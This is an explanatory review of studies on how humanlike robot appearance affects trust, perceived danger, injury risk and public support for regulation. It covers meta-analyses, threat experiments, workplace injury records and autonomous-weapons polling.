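In almost every setting, people like machines more when they see them as humanlike. The results for trust are mixed. In some settings people trusted the machines they found more humanlike much more, and in others much less. The plain average of the 24 trust correlations is 0.35, but weighting them by sample size halves it, which shows that larger studies tended to find weaker links. By one standard check, 23 unpublished studies with no effect would make the trust result non-significant, compared with 2,083 for willingness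 to use.

These correlations don't show that changing a machine's body would change people's answers. Blut and colleagues measured how humanlike customers thought a machine was, which depends on the customer as well as the design. Someone who already likes a robot may be more likely to call it humanlike. The link between human-likeness and willingness to use was also about as strong for robots with a humanoid design (0.36) as for others (0.33), so a machine doesn't seem to need a humanoid body to benefit from seeming human.

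The same data allow a crude estimate of how much a robot's body affects trust. Across nine results, a robot's physical features correlated with its perceived human-likeness at 0.51. If those features affected trust only by making the robot seem more human, their correlation with trust would be about 0.51 × 0.19, or 0.10, which would account for about 1% of the variation in trust. This estimate may well be too high because it assumes that the correlations are causal. However, it also leaves out other ways a body could affect trust, such as by looking strong or clumsy.

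The more recent meta-analysis, Zhou, Zhao and Zhao's *The Impact of Anthropomorphism in Artificial Intelligence Agents on Human-Agent Trust* (2025), pooled 62 studies with 18,878 people and also found a positive link, of moderate strength, between humanlike features and trust. Zhou and colleagues report moderate links for humanlike movement, personality and voice, but do not list appearance. The overall link was stronger for AI without a physical body than for robots, and stronger when people took part remotely rather than on site. Blut and colleagues also found that human-likeness was more closely linked to willingness to use virtual agents (0.38) than physical ones (0.30), though the difference disappeared when they controlled for other features of the studies. Online experiments may therefore overstate how much a humanlike design increases trust in a robot that is in the room.

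Blut and colleagues found a linear relationship between a robot's human-likeness and customers' responses, with no point at which greater human-likeness started to put customers off. They advise managers not to worry about the uncanny valley. That advice is reasonable for a robot like Pepper but riskier for an android, because Diel and colleagues found a large drop in liking for near-human figures. Few working service robots look that close to human.

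The evidence above is about what people say. There is less evidence about how they act, and it gives less support to the idea that a humanlike form increases trust. In the online game where people staked imaginary money on robot faces, the amounts did not rise steadily as the faces became more human.

### Feeling safe with a companion robot

Banerjee, Gonzalez Jimenez and Zheng (2025), in *Help please! Deriving social support from Geminoid DK, Pepper, and AIBO*, studied companion robots, which people might want to seem human. They asked 306 postgraduates who had moved abroad to study within the past year to imagine having had a companion robot when they arrived. Each student saw a picture of the android Geminoid DK, the humanoid Pepper or the robot dog AIBO, then rated on seven-point scales how humanlike and likeable it was, how safe they would have felt with it, and how much support it would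 have given them.

Expected support was similar for all three robots (3.24 for the android, 3.56 for Pepper and 3.66 for the robot dog AIBO), and the differences could be due to chance. Students rated the android as far more humanlike (4.92) than Pepper (2.96) or AIBO (2.85). They felt less safe with the android than with AIBO (3.53 against 4.25), a gap of about half a standard deviation.

When Banerjee and colleagues analysed all the ratings together, expected support rose with how humanlike a student found the robot, peaked at a moderate level and then fell. Perceived safety accounted for this curve in a mediation analysis, which tests whether a third measure can explain the link between two others. Students who found their robot extremely humanlike tended to feel less safe with it, and those who felt less safe expected less support. How likeable the robot seemed did not explain the curve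 overall, though it helped to explain it for Pepper.

The data don't establish that designers should stop at a moderate level of human-likeness. The students gave all their ratings in one sitting, so the order of cause and effect is an assumption. A student who couldn't imagine confiding in a machine might have ticked "tense" on the safety questions for that reason. Those questions were about whether the robot would make someone anxious or relaxed, agitated or calm, tense or secure, so they measured comfort more than fear of injury.

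The human-likeness ratings also don't reliably reflect the robots' shapes. A dog and a humanoid got nearly the same score, probably because two of the three questions were about how natural and how conscious the robot seemed. The random assignment supports only the comparison between the three pictures, and in that comparison the android's more human appearance did not increase expected support.

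### Does trust come with a mind?

A humanlike face might also increase trust indirectly, by suggesting that a robot has a mind. People who see a mind in a robot may assume that it is moral and trustworthy. Banks calls this possible shortcut the moral mind heuristic and tested it in three studies with a human-sized robot called Ray.

In the first study, 422 Americans read a claim about Ray, then watched a video in which the robot introduced itself. The claim either affirmed or denied one of four things: that Ray had a mind, could act morally, could be harmed or was trustworthy. Everyone then rated Ray on all four. The ratings were all positively correlated, from 0.17 to 0.51, but any two shared only 3% to 26% of their variation. Favourable claims raised the ratings overall and unfavourable ones lowered them, as Banks had predicted. But each claim most affected the rating it was about, so people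 were still distinguishing between the four qualities.

In the second study, 400 people saw a magazine cover, and for half of them it advertised good and decent robots. They then watched either the robot Ray or a woman give nearly the same introduction. The four ratings averaged just under 3 out of 7 for Ray and more than 5 for the woman. The cover advertising good robots raised Ray's average only from 2.83 to 2.99. People who gave higher ratings were willing to be closer to Ray or the woman, both physically and socially. Banks had expected the four ratings to correlate more strongly for a robot than for a human, but they correlated slightly more strongly for the human.

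The pattern did not hold when 42 students met Ray or the woman in person. Among those who met Ray, none of the four ratings reliably correlated with any other. The magazine cover no longer had any effect either. Students often said the robot was unsettling and mentioned the hiss of its air-driven limbs and its eyes, which stared or darted. Banks suggests that these distractions made people think more carefully, and argues that researchers may need to rely less on videos and written scenarios.

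The third study's sample was too small for a firm conclusion. Only about 21 students met the robot, and with a group that small a correlation has to exceed about 0.43 to be statistically significant. Some correlations in the second study were as low as 0.24, and the third study would probably have missed ones that weak. Most of the students were also studying information science, which may have made them harder to impress. None of the three studies included a mechanical robot, so they cannot show whether a humanoid body produces more trust than a plain one.

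### Does the form suit the job?

The best form may depend on the work, which might explain the mixed results for trust. According to the matching hypothesis, people trust a machine more when its looks suit its job, so a face would help a robot receptionist but not a robot forklift. Blut and colleagues cite a 2003 study by Goetz and co-workers in which people preferred humanlike robots for social roles and machinelike ones for investigative work, such as assisting in a laboratory. These preferences may not carry over to trust.

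The pooled results from customer service only partly support the hypothesis that sociable work calls for a humanlike machine. Perceived human-likeness correlated with willingness to use at 0.17 for services that deal with people's belongings, such as cleaning, storage and laundry, and at 0.36 for other services. That fits the hypothesis, but the lower figure comes from just four results with 132 people. The link should also be strong in education and entertainment, but it was weaker there (0.28) than elsewhere (0.42).

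Care in the home is a harder test, because it mixes intimate tasks with routine ones. *Attitudes towards Humanoid Robots for In-Home Assistance* (Radka, Layne and Cakmak, 2025) used AI-generated pictures to compare a humanoid with special-purpose machines helping an older person with eight tasks. Its two online studies, in the United States and Britain, had 40 and 36 participants. The table shows how many of the 40 people in the first study chose each machine. The remaining few found neither acceptable.

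| Task | Special-purpose machine | Chose the humanoid | Chose the special-purpose machine | Either is fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eating | Feeding device | 17 | 13 | 8 |
| Dressing | Robot arm | 22 | 13 | 2 |
| Medication | Medication device | 13 | 23 | 4 |
| Getting around | Motorised wheelchair | 9 | 27 | 3 |
| Stairs | Stairlift | 10 | 28 | 2 |
| Cooking | Robot arm | 17 | 9 | 11 |
| Vacuuming | Robot vacuum cleaner | 8 | 25 | 5 |
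| Laundry | Robot arm | 16 | 12 | 8 |
| Overall | Several separate machines | 15 | 18 | 7 |

The humanoid led for dressing, which is intimate, but also for laundry, which isn't. The second study suggests that people may simply have preferred a device they knew worked, and chosen the humanoid when there wasn't one. In that study, more people ranked the humanoid first for dressing, cooking and laundry, and the special-purpose machine first for the other five tasks. Those five are the only tasks whose special-purpose machine already exists as a product. For the three where the humanoid led, the alternative was an imagined robot arm, and one participant called the cooking arm "a little scary with silver ware".

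Overall, 58% of the second group ranked special-purpose machines first, and about 36% ranked the humanoid first. People did not rate the humanoid as safer or more reliable for any of the eight tasks, and they felt significantly safer with the special-purpose machine for five of them. They objected most to a humanoid carrying someone up or down the stairs, because they feared it would stumble or run out of battery. Even so, most people found the idea of a humanoid helper acceptable, and just under 20% rejected it overall.

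People who would depend on a humanoid robot may be less open to it. At a 2025 workshop on caregiving robots, Radka and colleagues asked six panelists with disabilities whether they would like a humanoid to help them with everyday tasks, and all six said no. One compared the idea to building a self-driving car by putting a humanoid in the driver's seat. Six people are too few to represent others, but they answered from experience of needing help and, unlike most of the survey participants, already used robots for help at home.

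There is less evidence about industrial and dangerous work. In the mine experiments, people gave the mechanical and the humanoid repair robot similar ratings on a scale that included trust, even though the mechanical one seems better suited to repairing equipment. For bomb disposal, rescue and similar work, the anecdotes about Sgt. Talon and SWORD suggest that people care more about a robot's record than its shape, but two anecdotes can't test the hypothesis. So far, there is better evidence that people prefer a robot whose form suits its task than that they trust it more.

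### When a body promises too much

Overtrust is trust that goes beyond what a machine can do, and a humanlike body could encourage it by suggesting abilities the machine lacks. People may expect a robot with eyes to see what is in front of it, one with hands to hold on firmly, and one with a face to notice that someone is in pain. The robot's cameras may be somewhere else, its grip may be weak, and its software may not recognise pain. A mechanical-looking robot can mislead people too, but a stairlift's appearance suggests few abilities beyond carrying someone up and down stairs.

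Looks can also make people warier than they need to be. Some participants in the home study disliked the humanoid's blank black face, which one compared to a security camera. "I would feel my family data is being collected," this person wrote, "just by looking at it." People worried more about privacy with the humanoid than with the special-purpose machine for dressing, medication and stairs. People can't tell from a robot's face what it records, and a robot vacuum cleaner may also carry a camera.

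Radka and colleagues told all participants to assume that the robots had been "extensively tested" and "approved by the FDA", the US agency that regulates medical devices. Some gave this as their reason for trusting the humanoid to work reliably. The fairly high ratings for safety and reliability would probably have been lower without this reassurance. A company's advertising could have a similar effect on buyers, whether or not the product was safe and reliable.

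If the moral mind heuristic holds up, it would give designers an easy way to create overtrust. Banks describes a household robot that warns people it could break if they mistreat it. People who hear this might also credit the robot with a mind, good morals and trustworthiness, although being breakable has nothing to do with being reliable. Banks acknowledges that critics could see this as exploitative, since the robot would be signalling a capacity it doesn't have. The live study suggests that such a warning might work less well on someone standing next to a hissing machine.

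None of the appearance studies described here shows that a humanlike body causes overtrust, because they measured opinions without varying how well the machine worked. A better experiment would give a humanoid and a mechanical robot the same task, make each reliable for half the participants and unreliable for the rest, and record how soon people step in. It would show overtrust if people took longer to step in with the unreliable humanoid than with the unreliable mechanical robot. The same delay with the reliable humanoid would be an improvement, because it would let a capable machine do its work.

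## Does a humanlike machine seem more dangerous, and is it?

People decide how soon to step in when a machine goes wrong partly by how dangerous they think it is. A pedestrian may cross the road to avoid a two-legged delivery robot but walk past a car factory without thinking about the robot arms inside, even though machines like those arms account for most of the serious robot injuries on record.

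### Why some hazards frighten people more than others

Starting in the 1970s, the American psychologist Paul Slovic and his colleagues asked people to rate dozens of hazards, from nuclear power to bicycles, on qualities such as how new they were and how well anyone could control them. *Perception of risk* (1987), Slovic's summary of this work, groups the qualities into two factors. Dread is how uncontrollable, catastrophic and deadly people find a hazard, and unfamiliarity is how new, poorly understood or hard to observe it is. People rated hazards as riskier the more dread they provoked, and unfamiliarity mattered less. Experts mostly judged risk by expected deaths. College students ranked nuclear power the riskiest of 30 activities and technologies, while experts ranked it 20th.

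Humanoid robots should score high on unfamiliarity, since few people have met one. They may also provoke dread, because films have taught people to imagine them getting out of control. Slovic added that a small accident in an unfamiliar system can alarm people more than a large one in a familiar system, because they take it as a warning of worse to come.

That may explain the reaction to a martial arts show in China in 2026, where a humanoid robot kicked a small child in the stomach. Prada (2026) reported in *Humanoid Robot Kicks Small Child in the Stomach During Public Demonstration* that engineers said the robot was working "as intended". Kowal (2026), in the Polish article *Robot kopnął dziecko podczas pokazu*, called the kick accidental and said the episode ended happily, but thought it was time to reopen the discussion about the safety of humanoids. A forklift that bumped a child at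 a trade fair would probably not have made the news in Poland.

"Dangerous" can also mean different things. Robot researchers have borrowed a distinction from psychologists who study relations between ethnic and national groups. A realistic threat is a threat to a group's jobs, safety or resources, such as robots taking over nursing. An identity threat is a threat to what makes the group distinctive, such as a lifelike robot that seems to cheapen being human. A person can feel either threat without fearing that a robot will injure them. *The Perceived Danger (PD) Scale* (2025) points out that most questionnaires ask how safe a robot seems, and argues that danger needs its own scale. The experiments below came before that scale, and their questions about threat only partly concern physical harm.

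### The android that outperforms people

Yogeeswaran, Złotowski and colleagues (2016), in *The Interactive Effects of Robot Anthropomorphism and Robot Ability on Perceived Threat*, showed American online workers a four-minute documentary-style film. Robots cleaned, drove and looked after old people while a narrator described progress in robotics. Some viewers saw a one-minute interview with Geminoid HI-2, an android copy of the engineer who designed it, and others saw one with NAO, a doll-sized humanoid. Both robots had the same recorded voice, and a plain background hid the difference in their size.

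The film also varied what people heard about the robots' abilities. In every version, viewers learned that the new robots could lift weights, play tennis and chess, and solve problems. In half of the versions, the robot and the narrator added that these robots could outperform humans at those tasks. The team recruited 331 people and excluded 20 who had not finished or finished too quickly to have watched the film, leaving 311 in groups of 71 to 86.

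An earlier pilot study tested the two interviews on 85 people. Viewers rated the android as more humanlike than NAO (5.10 versus 4.05 out of 7) but thought the two robots were about equally capable of the physical and mental tasks. So if the android seemed more threatening in the main study, it was probably not because people thought it was stronger or smarter.

After the film, participants answered five questions about realistic threat and five about identity threat. They then read about the National Robotics Initiative, a US government research programme, and said how much they supported it and the use of taxpayers' money for robotics research. The table gives the average answers.

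| Measure | Android, outperforms people | NAO, outperforms people | Android, no comparison | NAO, no comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic threat (1–7) | 4.88 | 4.25 | 4.33 | 4.49 |
| Identity threat (1–7) | 4.56 | 3.65 | 3.87 | 3.74 |
| Support for robotics research (1–10) | 5.12 | 5.85 | 5.94 | 5.21 |

People felt more threatened only when a robot both looked humanlike and was said to outperform humans. Among people who heard that the robots could outperform humans, those who saw the android felt more realistic threat (*p* = .002) and more identity threat (*p* < .001) than those who saw NAO. The gap was about half a standard deviation for realistic threat and slightly larger for identity threat. Among people who heard no comparison, the android and NAO produced nearly the same answers (*p* = .47 and .63). The claim about ability also made no reliable difference among people who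 saw NAO.

This is an interaction, and the groups of about 78 people were rather small for measuring one. The android's effect on realistic threat was 0.79 points larger with the claim than without it (95% confidence interval about 0.2 to 1.4). The interaction accounts for about 2% of the variation in people's answers.

People who saw the android supported research funding 0.73 points less than those who saw NAO when the claim was included, and 0.73 points more when it was not. Averaged over the two versions, support was 5.53 for both robots, so the android's appearance had no overall effect. The evidence for each gap on its own is weak (*p* = .05 and .07), but the evidence that the claim changed the direction of the gap is stronger (*p* = .008). Being good at chess and tennis seems, if anything, to have increased support among people who saw NAO and reduced it among those who saw the android.

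Yogeeswaran and colleagues suggest that when an android outperforms people, they can no longer distinguish themselves from it by looks or ability, while a superior humanoid still looks like a tool under human control. They also mention films in which androids fight humans as a possible explanation. The data cannot show which explanation is right, and the study used only one android and one humanoid, NAO. NAO's size or cuteness could have mattered as much as its lack of skin and hair.

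The study provides little evidence about physical danger, because its questions were about robots in general and its realistic-threat scale averages worries about jobs with worries about safety. Neither robot could do much harm to a bystander, since Geminoid HI-2 is a seated, remotely operated figure that cannot walk and NAO weighs about five kilograms. People found Geminoid, the android, more threatening because of what it represented.

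### Machines that blur the line

Unlike Yogeeswaran's team, the psychologists Ferrari, Paladino and Jetten included a mechanical robot in two experiments published the same year. They started from the finding that people like their own group to be distinct from others and react badly when the boundary blurs. On that reasoning, a robot that people could mistake for a person should trouble them most.

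In the first experiment, 182 people each saw photographs of one robot, which was mechanical, humanoid or android. They rated their agreement with four statements about it, such as that it could damage relations between people, or that someone could easily use it for evil. On a seven-point scale, perceived damage averaged 2.19 for mechanical robots, 2.62 for humanoids and 3.23 for androids. The difference between mechanical robots and humanoids could be due to chance (*p* = .08), but the difference between humanoids and androids was clearer. All three averages were below the neutral midpoint of 4, so people on the whole disagreed that even the androids would do such damage.

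In the second experiment, 51 Italian students, nearly all women, rated all three kinds of robot. The averages were 2.78, 3.08 and, for androids, 4.16. Androids may have stood out more this time because the students could compare the three kinds. The students also rated how much each kind blurred the difference between humans and machines, and androids again scored far higher than humanoids (4.47 against 2.72).

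The first experiment helps explain why humanoids caused less concern. People rated humanoids 6.23 out of 7 for how much they looked like a robot, and mechanical robots only 5.07. Most people think a robot looks like a humanoid, so a head and two legs do little to blur the line between humans and machines, while skin and hair do much more.

*I, Robot* (Müller, Gao and colleagues, 2021) repeated the photograph study three times, with 55, 60 and 67 Dutch students. Each time, robots that people found more humanlike also seemed to blur the line between humans and machines more, and robots that blurred it more seemed more damaging. In the third study, which used new pictures, this pattern did not hold when comparing mechanical with humanoid robots, though it still held for androids. The new mechanical robots had arms and heads, which may have made them look more like the humanoid ones.

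Müller and colleagues also asked how much mind people saw in the robots. Perceived mind was linked to perceived damage in some comparisons but not in others, and it explained the effect of a robot's type much less consistently than its looks did. They note that their samples may have been too small to detect a weaker effect of mind. The participants were young and mostly female, and they were looking at photographs. The statistics are consistent with looks affecting blurring, which then affects perceived damage, but the researchers varied only the looks. Someone who already finds androids sinister might agree with every unfavourable statement about them, including the one about blurring.

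### Do looks or abilities matter more?

The photographs made androids seem more damaging without any claim about what they could do, whereas in the film an android alone had no effect on how threatening robots seemed. The likeliest reason is that Ferrari's team asked about the robot in the picture, while Yogeeswaran's asked about robots in general after a film that showed several others. An android's face may make people warier of that android without making them warier of robots in general.

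Descriptions of what robots can do seem to affect judgments more broadly. Złotowski, Yogeeswaran and Bartneck (2017), in *Can we control it?*, showed Americans a video of robots doing various tasks. Some viewers were told that the robots were autonomous and could disregard human commands, and others that the robots could only follow commands. The first group saw robots in general as a greater threat, both realistic and to human identity, had more negative attitudes toward them, and was more opposed to robotics research. Realistic threat often explained the opposition better than identity threat did. The earlier study's results also suggested this, since support for research had a stronger negative correlation with realistic threat (−0.45) than with identity threat (−0.30).

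This fits Slovic's account, in which lack of control is part of dread. But the description combined independence with disobedience, and people may have minded only the disobedience. *Robocalypse?*, a German experiment with 163 students, used written descriptions to vary the autonomy of a robot called VIVA without suggesting defiance. Autonomy did not change how many conflicting thoughts and feelings the students reported. They felt more torn about the more autonomous robot, but the difference was no longer significant once the researchers adjusted for other factors.

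A machine can also be threatening without a humanlike body. For a doctoral dissertation, Grundke had 104 people work with a NAO robot and 589 work online with a simulated AI. Participants felt their status was threatened when the machine did job-relevant tasks better than humans. But those who felt more threatened were more willing to interact with the machine, perhaps because a machine that can outdo them is also a useful colleague.

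This evidence suggests that what people hear about a machine's abilities and obedience affects their worries about jobs and safety more than its looks do. Looks matter more for worries about human uniqueness, and mostly for androids. Nobody has yet varied a robot's shape and its obedience in the same experiment. If the pattern in the 2016 film holds, a disobedient android would alarm people more than a disobedient factory arm, by more than their looks alone could explain.

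### Which robots hurt people

Records of actual injuries involve different machines. *Robot-related injuries in the workplace* (2024) found 77 robot accidents from 2015 to 2022 in the severe injury reports that US employers must file when, for example, a worker is hospitalized or loses a finger. Fifty-four of these involved robots fixed in place and caused 66 injuries, mostly lost fingers and broken bones in the head or torso. The other 23 involved robots that move around and caused 27 injuries, mostly broken legs and feet.

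Deaths are rarer. *Robot‐related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017* (Layne, 2023) found 41 deaths in 26 years of national records, most of them cases where a robot struck or crushed someone. In South Korea, *Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots* counted 369 accidents that injured robot operators between 2009 and 2019. Manufacturing accounted for 355 of these and had 89% of the country's industrial robots, so it had roughly three times as many accidents per robot as other sectors.

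The typical dangerous robot is therefore a strong, fast arm bolted to a factory floor and looks nothing like a person. But we can't conclude from these records that humanoids are safer, because hardly any were at work when the accidents happened. Their numbers are now growing quickly. According to HumanoidMegaHub's *The global humanoid robot index*, market analysts Counterpoint Research counted more than 16,000 humanoids shipped in the third quarter of 2026 and more than 38,000 in the year to that point.

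A clean safety record so far would be little evidence that humanoids are safer than factory arms. The US reports contain about ten severe accidents a year. If American industry had about 300,000 robots in those years, which is the right order of magnitude, that is about three accidents per 100,000 robots a year. At that rate, 38,000 humanoids would cause about one severe accident a year worldwide, and about 30% of years would have none. Learning whether humanoids are more or less dangerous than factory arms would take several years of careful reporting or a much larger fleet.

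Injury reporting will also have to change. Most of the growth in 2026 came from theme parks, shops and other public venues, where the people at risk are often visitors, but workplace injury reports cover employees. If the martial arts show had taken place in Ohio, those reports would not have included the child who was kicked.

### What two legs add

Engineers have good reason to worry about two-legged robots, which must keep correcting their balance to stay upright. Cutting the power, the usual emergency measure, leaves a wheeled robot where it is but can make a two-legged one fall on someone nearby.

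Suppose a humanoid is 1.7 metres tall, weighs 70 kilograms and topples like a rigid, uniform pole. Its centre of mass drops 0.85 metres, which releases

E = mgh = 70 × 9.8 × 0.85 ≈ 580 joules

A wheeled robot of the same weight, rolling at a brisk walking pace of 1.5 metres per second, carries ½mv², or about 80 joules. The falling robot has about seven times as much energy. The top of the pole used to model it hits the ground at √(3gL), where L is the pole's length, or about 7 metres per second (25 km/h). A real humanoid would bend at the joints or try to catch itself, so these figures are on the high side. They are also lower for smaller robots. A falling NAO releases about 15 joules, which might hurt someone's toe.

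*Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviews 121 studies published from 2021 to 2025. Most concern physical safety, including ways to avoid collisions, make joints give way on contact, and keep control during a fall or after a part fails. Far fewer deal with cybersecurity, though a hacked humanoid is as heavy and strong as a faulty one. Sárosi also found that safety standards lag behind the technology.

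In September 2026 the American company Agility Robotics unveiled a humanoid designed to work safely near people, which Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026) called a milestone for the industry. The robot drops to its knees when someone comes round a corner, presumably because kneeling lowers its centre of gravity and leaves it less far to fall, so it can stop without toppling. Tangermann (2026), in *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear*, described the same movement as cowering. The human shape makes an engineering precaution look like an emotion, and people who think the robot is frightened may not realise that kneeling has made a heavy machine safe to approach.

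Some hazards of humanoids have little to do with resembling a person. Landymore (2026), in *This Has to Be the Most Amazing Robot Death We've Ever Seen*, describes a Chinese robot that ran into a wall while training for a competition, fell on its back and threw out a shower of sparks. It fell because it had legs, but any robot with a powerful battery or motor can throw sparks. A humanoid's arms can crush a hand for the same reason an industrial arm can. But a factory can fence off an industrial arm, while companies sell humanoids on the promise that they can work in places built for people, so the shape adds to the danger partly by bringing the machine closer.

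The face, skin and hair that make androids seem the most threatening add almost nothing to the force of a collision, and soft skin might even cushion it. But a machine that passes for a person could deceive someone, so it is not irrational to agree with the statement in Ferrari's questionnaire about using the robot to fool people. So far, though, criminals have found it easier to deceive people with software alone, as in the kidnapping scam with a cloned voice. A friendly face might also lead people to trust a machine beyond its abilities and stand too close.

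### What people say they fear

Published evidence from 2025 and 2026 on how many people fear humanoid robots is thin. The most direct comes from South Korea, where *Robots in the City* (2026) asked 25 people to judge how safe streets felt with and without robots, including humanoids and delivery robots. Fifteen of them then described what had mattered most to them. The sample is far too small to estimate public opinion, but the comments show the reasons for their judgments.

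Several of these worries match real hazards. A man in his thirties worried about bumping into a malfunctioning robot, especially a humanoid, because he had seen on YouTube that one "moves dangerously, like a seizure, when it falls". A man in his twenties thought a humanoid could injure someone but a delivery robot was unlikely to. Another found a robot on a narrow road a burden because it blocked the way, a problem unrelated to its shape.

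Other comments are closer to Slovic's unfamiliarity. A woman in her fifties said that humanoids did not feel familiar yet. A woman in her thirties felt uneasy because it was hard to know what the humanoid was for. People can guess that a box on wheels is carrying a parcel, but a human figure could be there to do almost anything. A woman in her twenties said that meeting a humanoid on a street at night would be very scary, and gave no reason.

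Only some of this fear should fade as people get used to the machines. A sign on the robot's chest saying what it is doing might reassure the woman who wondered about its purpose, but it would do nothing about the fall that worried the man who watches YouTube. A national survey that asked only whether people fear "humanoid robots" would count both answers as the same. A useful survey would have to show everyone a picture of a particular machine, give its height and weight, and ask separately about injury, jobs and what it means to be human.

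## Does a humanlike form change support for regulation?

Few researchers have directly tested whether a machine's appearance changes the rules people want for it. Most experiments on appearance don't include questions about policy, and those on policy usually vary only a label or a written description. Measuring fear doesn't answer the question, because someone afraid of a walking robot may want a law against it or may simply avoid it.

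"Support for regulation" also covers several opinions that can change independently. These include views on banning a machine's manufacture or use, publicly funding its development, limiting how it operates, and holding companies liable for accidents. Someone can want both public funding and strict rules, such as a speed limit for delivery robots or an order to delete their video. A witness who sees a two-legged delivery robot knock someone down might oppose a ban, favour a speed limit and want the owner to pay the hospital bill.

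The film experiment by Yogeeswaran and colleagues measured only support for funding, and the android's looks made no difference to it on average. Other researchers have tested how pictures affect views on a mixture of funding and bans, and how a robot's design affects views on specific rules and liability.

### Pictures next to a question about AI

In *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues (2021) ran an experiment within a nationally representative online survey of 1,936 American adults. Everyone read a definition of AI as machines that make decisions and think much as humans do. Some then read that AI could make people safer and solve many of the world's problems. Others read that it could "spell the end of humanity", and the rest read both claims or neither.

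The pictures also varied. Some participants saw none. Others saw an Amazon Echo Dot speaker and the logo of Apple's assistant Siri, and others saw two real humanoid robots, from SoftBank and Huawei. The rest saw film villains: a Terminator, the logo of Skynet (the AI behind the Terminators) and the robot Ultron. Combining the four texts with the four picture conditions made 16 groups of about 120 people each.

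Participants rated how strongly they supported or opposed developing AI, spending public money on AI research, and banning AI altogether. The researchers reversed the ratings for the ban and averaged the three into a score from 0 to 4, where 4 means strong support for AI.

The pictures had no reliable effect on their own (*p* = .25). More than 450 people viewed each set, enough for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.18 standard deviations between two sets, so any average effect of humanoid robots on this score is probably small. The text had a small effect. People who read the optimistic claim scored 2.59 and those who read the alarming one scored 2.41 (*d* = 0.17), but neither group differed reliably from people who read no claim (2.50).

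Pictures and text did interact (*p* = .01). Support for AI was highest (2.70) among people who read the optimistic claim and saw the Echo Dot and Siri, and lowest (2.22) among those who read the alarming claim and saw the film villains. Bingaman and colleagues suggest that people can't easily tell what a picture of AI implies until matching words help them interpret it.

That gap of about half a standard deviation overstates the effect of the pictures. It combines their effect with that of the text, and it compares the most extreme of 16 groups. With groups this size, the highest and lowest averages would typically differ by about 0.3 points through chance alone. The comparison is also weak evidence about human-likeness, because Ultron is a villain who tried to exterminate humanity, as well as being more humanlike than a smart speaker. The real humanoid robots were in neither of the extreme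 groups.

The score averages answers to three questions, so the published figures would not show whether a picture increased support for a ban without reducing willingness to fund research. The researchers also did not ask about any rule short of a ban. The survey ran from 17 to 27 March 2020, more than two years before ChatGPT was released. Most Americans have since used an AI tool, and their own experience may now weaken the effect of a picture.

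### A delivery robot with a head

In *To Smile or Not to Smile*, Schneider, Billah and Fitter asked 100 people about specific rules and liability. Each person saw a photograph and three short videos of one of two real delivery robots, with 50 people per robot. Starship is a white box on six wheels, about two feet across, that works on more than 30 American college campuses. Dax is taller and has a head on a movable neck, with animated eyes that can turn into hearts. It also runs on wheels, so it is humanlike only in its face and gestures.

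In the videos, Dax turns to look at the person filming and shakes its head when someone blocks its path. Starship swerves past and speeds up. When a customer collects an order, Starship tells them to "keep it real", and Dax makes contented noises.

People rated Dax as warmer (*p* = .012) and more competent (*p* = .039). The paper reports effect sizes of *d* = 2.497 and 2.138, which can't be right. With 50 people in each group, a gap of 2.5 standard deviations would produce a *p*-value far below one in a billion. The printed numbers look like *t* values, the test statistics used to calculate *p*. If so, the effect sizes are about 0.5 and 0.43, which are medium-sized.

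Participants also ranked five demands on the robots' operators by importance. Those who had seen Dax gave higher priority to deleting saved personal data quickly (*p* = .013), while those who had seen Starship gave higher priority to explaining what data the robot collects and why (*p* = .020). Schneider and colleagues think this is because Dax has an obvious camera in its head and Starship's cameras are harder to spot. People who can see a camera may want the footage deleted, and people who can't may want to know whether they are being filmed.

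This is the best evidence so far that a robot's design affects which rules people want, but it is weak. The answers are rankings, so they show people's priorities, not how much regulation they want overall. The researchers tested eleven such concerns, and neither result would remain significant after a strict correction for that many tests. They also report a significant difference in worry about noise with a printed *p* of .447, presumably a misprint for .047. The explanation about cameras is plausible, but it concerns a visible camera more than a humanlike face.

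Participants read about two accidents and chose whether to hold the robot, themselves, the company, the operators or someone else liable for each. In one, the robot ran into them on the pavement and caused a minor injury, and in the other they backed their car into the robot. Answers did not differ significantly between Dax and Starship for either accident (*p* = .139 and .075). With 50 people per group, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference, so it doesn't show that a head has no effect on judgments of liability.

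People were more willing to help Dax than Starship after the pavement collision (*p* = .014). Some people also said that Dax could manipulate people socially, but nobody said this of Starship. A company that gives its robot a friendly head might gain some sympathy but also attract worries about manipulation. The robots also differ in height, voice, noise and behaviour, so the study can't show how much the head contributed.

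### Opinions on autonomous weapons

More research has examined support for banning autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human input. Campaigners call them "killer robots", a phrase that brings to mind the Terminator more than a drone. Public opinion has some legal relevance because the Martens Clause, a provision of the laws of war, refers to the "dictates of public conscience". Supporters of a ban therefore cite polls, and opponents accuse them of frightening people with science fiction.

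In 2013 Charli Carpenter tested whether the label "killer robots" affects Americans' views of autonomous weapons, and described the results on the politics blog Duck of Minerva. Half of the 1,000 participants read about "autonomous weapons" and half about "killer robots", and a separate question contrasted robotic weapons with "lethal robots". The wording made almost no difference to their opposition to the weapons or their support for a campaign to ban them. The margin of error for comparing two groups of 500 is about six percentage points, so the label could still have had a small effect.

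Carpenter and Kevin Young later asked whether films had shaped these opinions, apparently using the same survey, and summarised the results on Good Authority. Half the participants said which science fiction films and programmes they had seen, then gave their opinion of the weapons. The other half gave their opinion first. Being reminded of the films had no significant effect overall. People who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to the weapons, and more strongly so if the film questions came first.

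Other researchers varied what the weapons could do. Carpenter discusses the best-known of these experiments, by Michael Horowitz, in *how not to measure the public conscience* (Duck of Minerva, 2016). Without added context, 48% of Horowitz's participants opposed autonomous weapons, 38% supported them and 15% were unsure. Support rose when participants read that the weapons would protect American troops or work better than the alternatives.

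Carpenter objected that this design was biased because it gave people reasons to like the weapons but no scenarios in which they malfunctioned or killed civilians. Carpenter thought such scenarios could have pushed opinion the other way. In *Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons*, Horowitz (2016) replied that most people already opposed the weapons, so the useful question was whether favourable information could change their minds. Both agree that context matters, but they disagree about whether the opinion people give without it is their real one.

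Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka, in *Algorithmic Aversion?*, measured how much opinion can change. In June 2022 they gave 999 Americans a scenario in which a United Nations mission wants to attack a suspected insurgent camp in a Nigerian village. Participants chose between a drone flown by a remote human pilot and an autonomous one. When the scenario did not mention the autonomous drone's accuracy, only 7% chose it.

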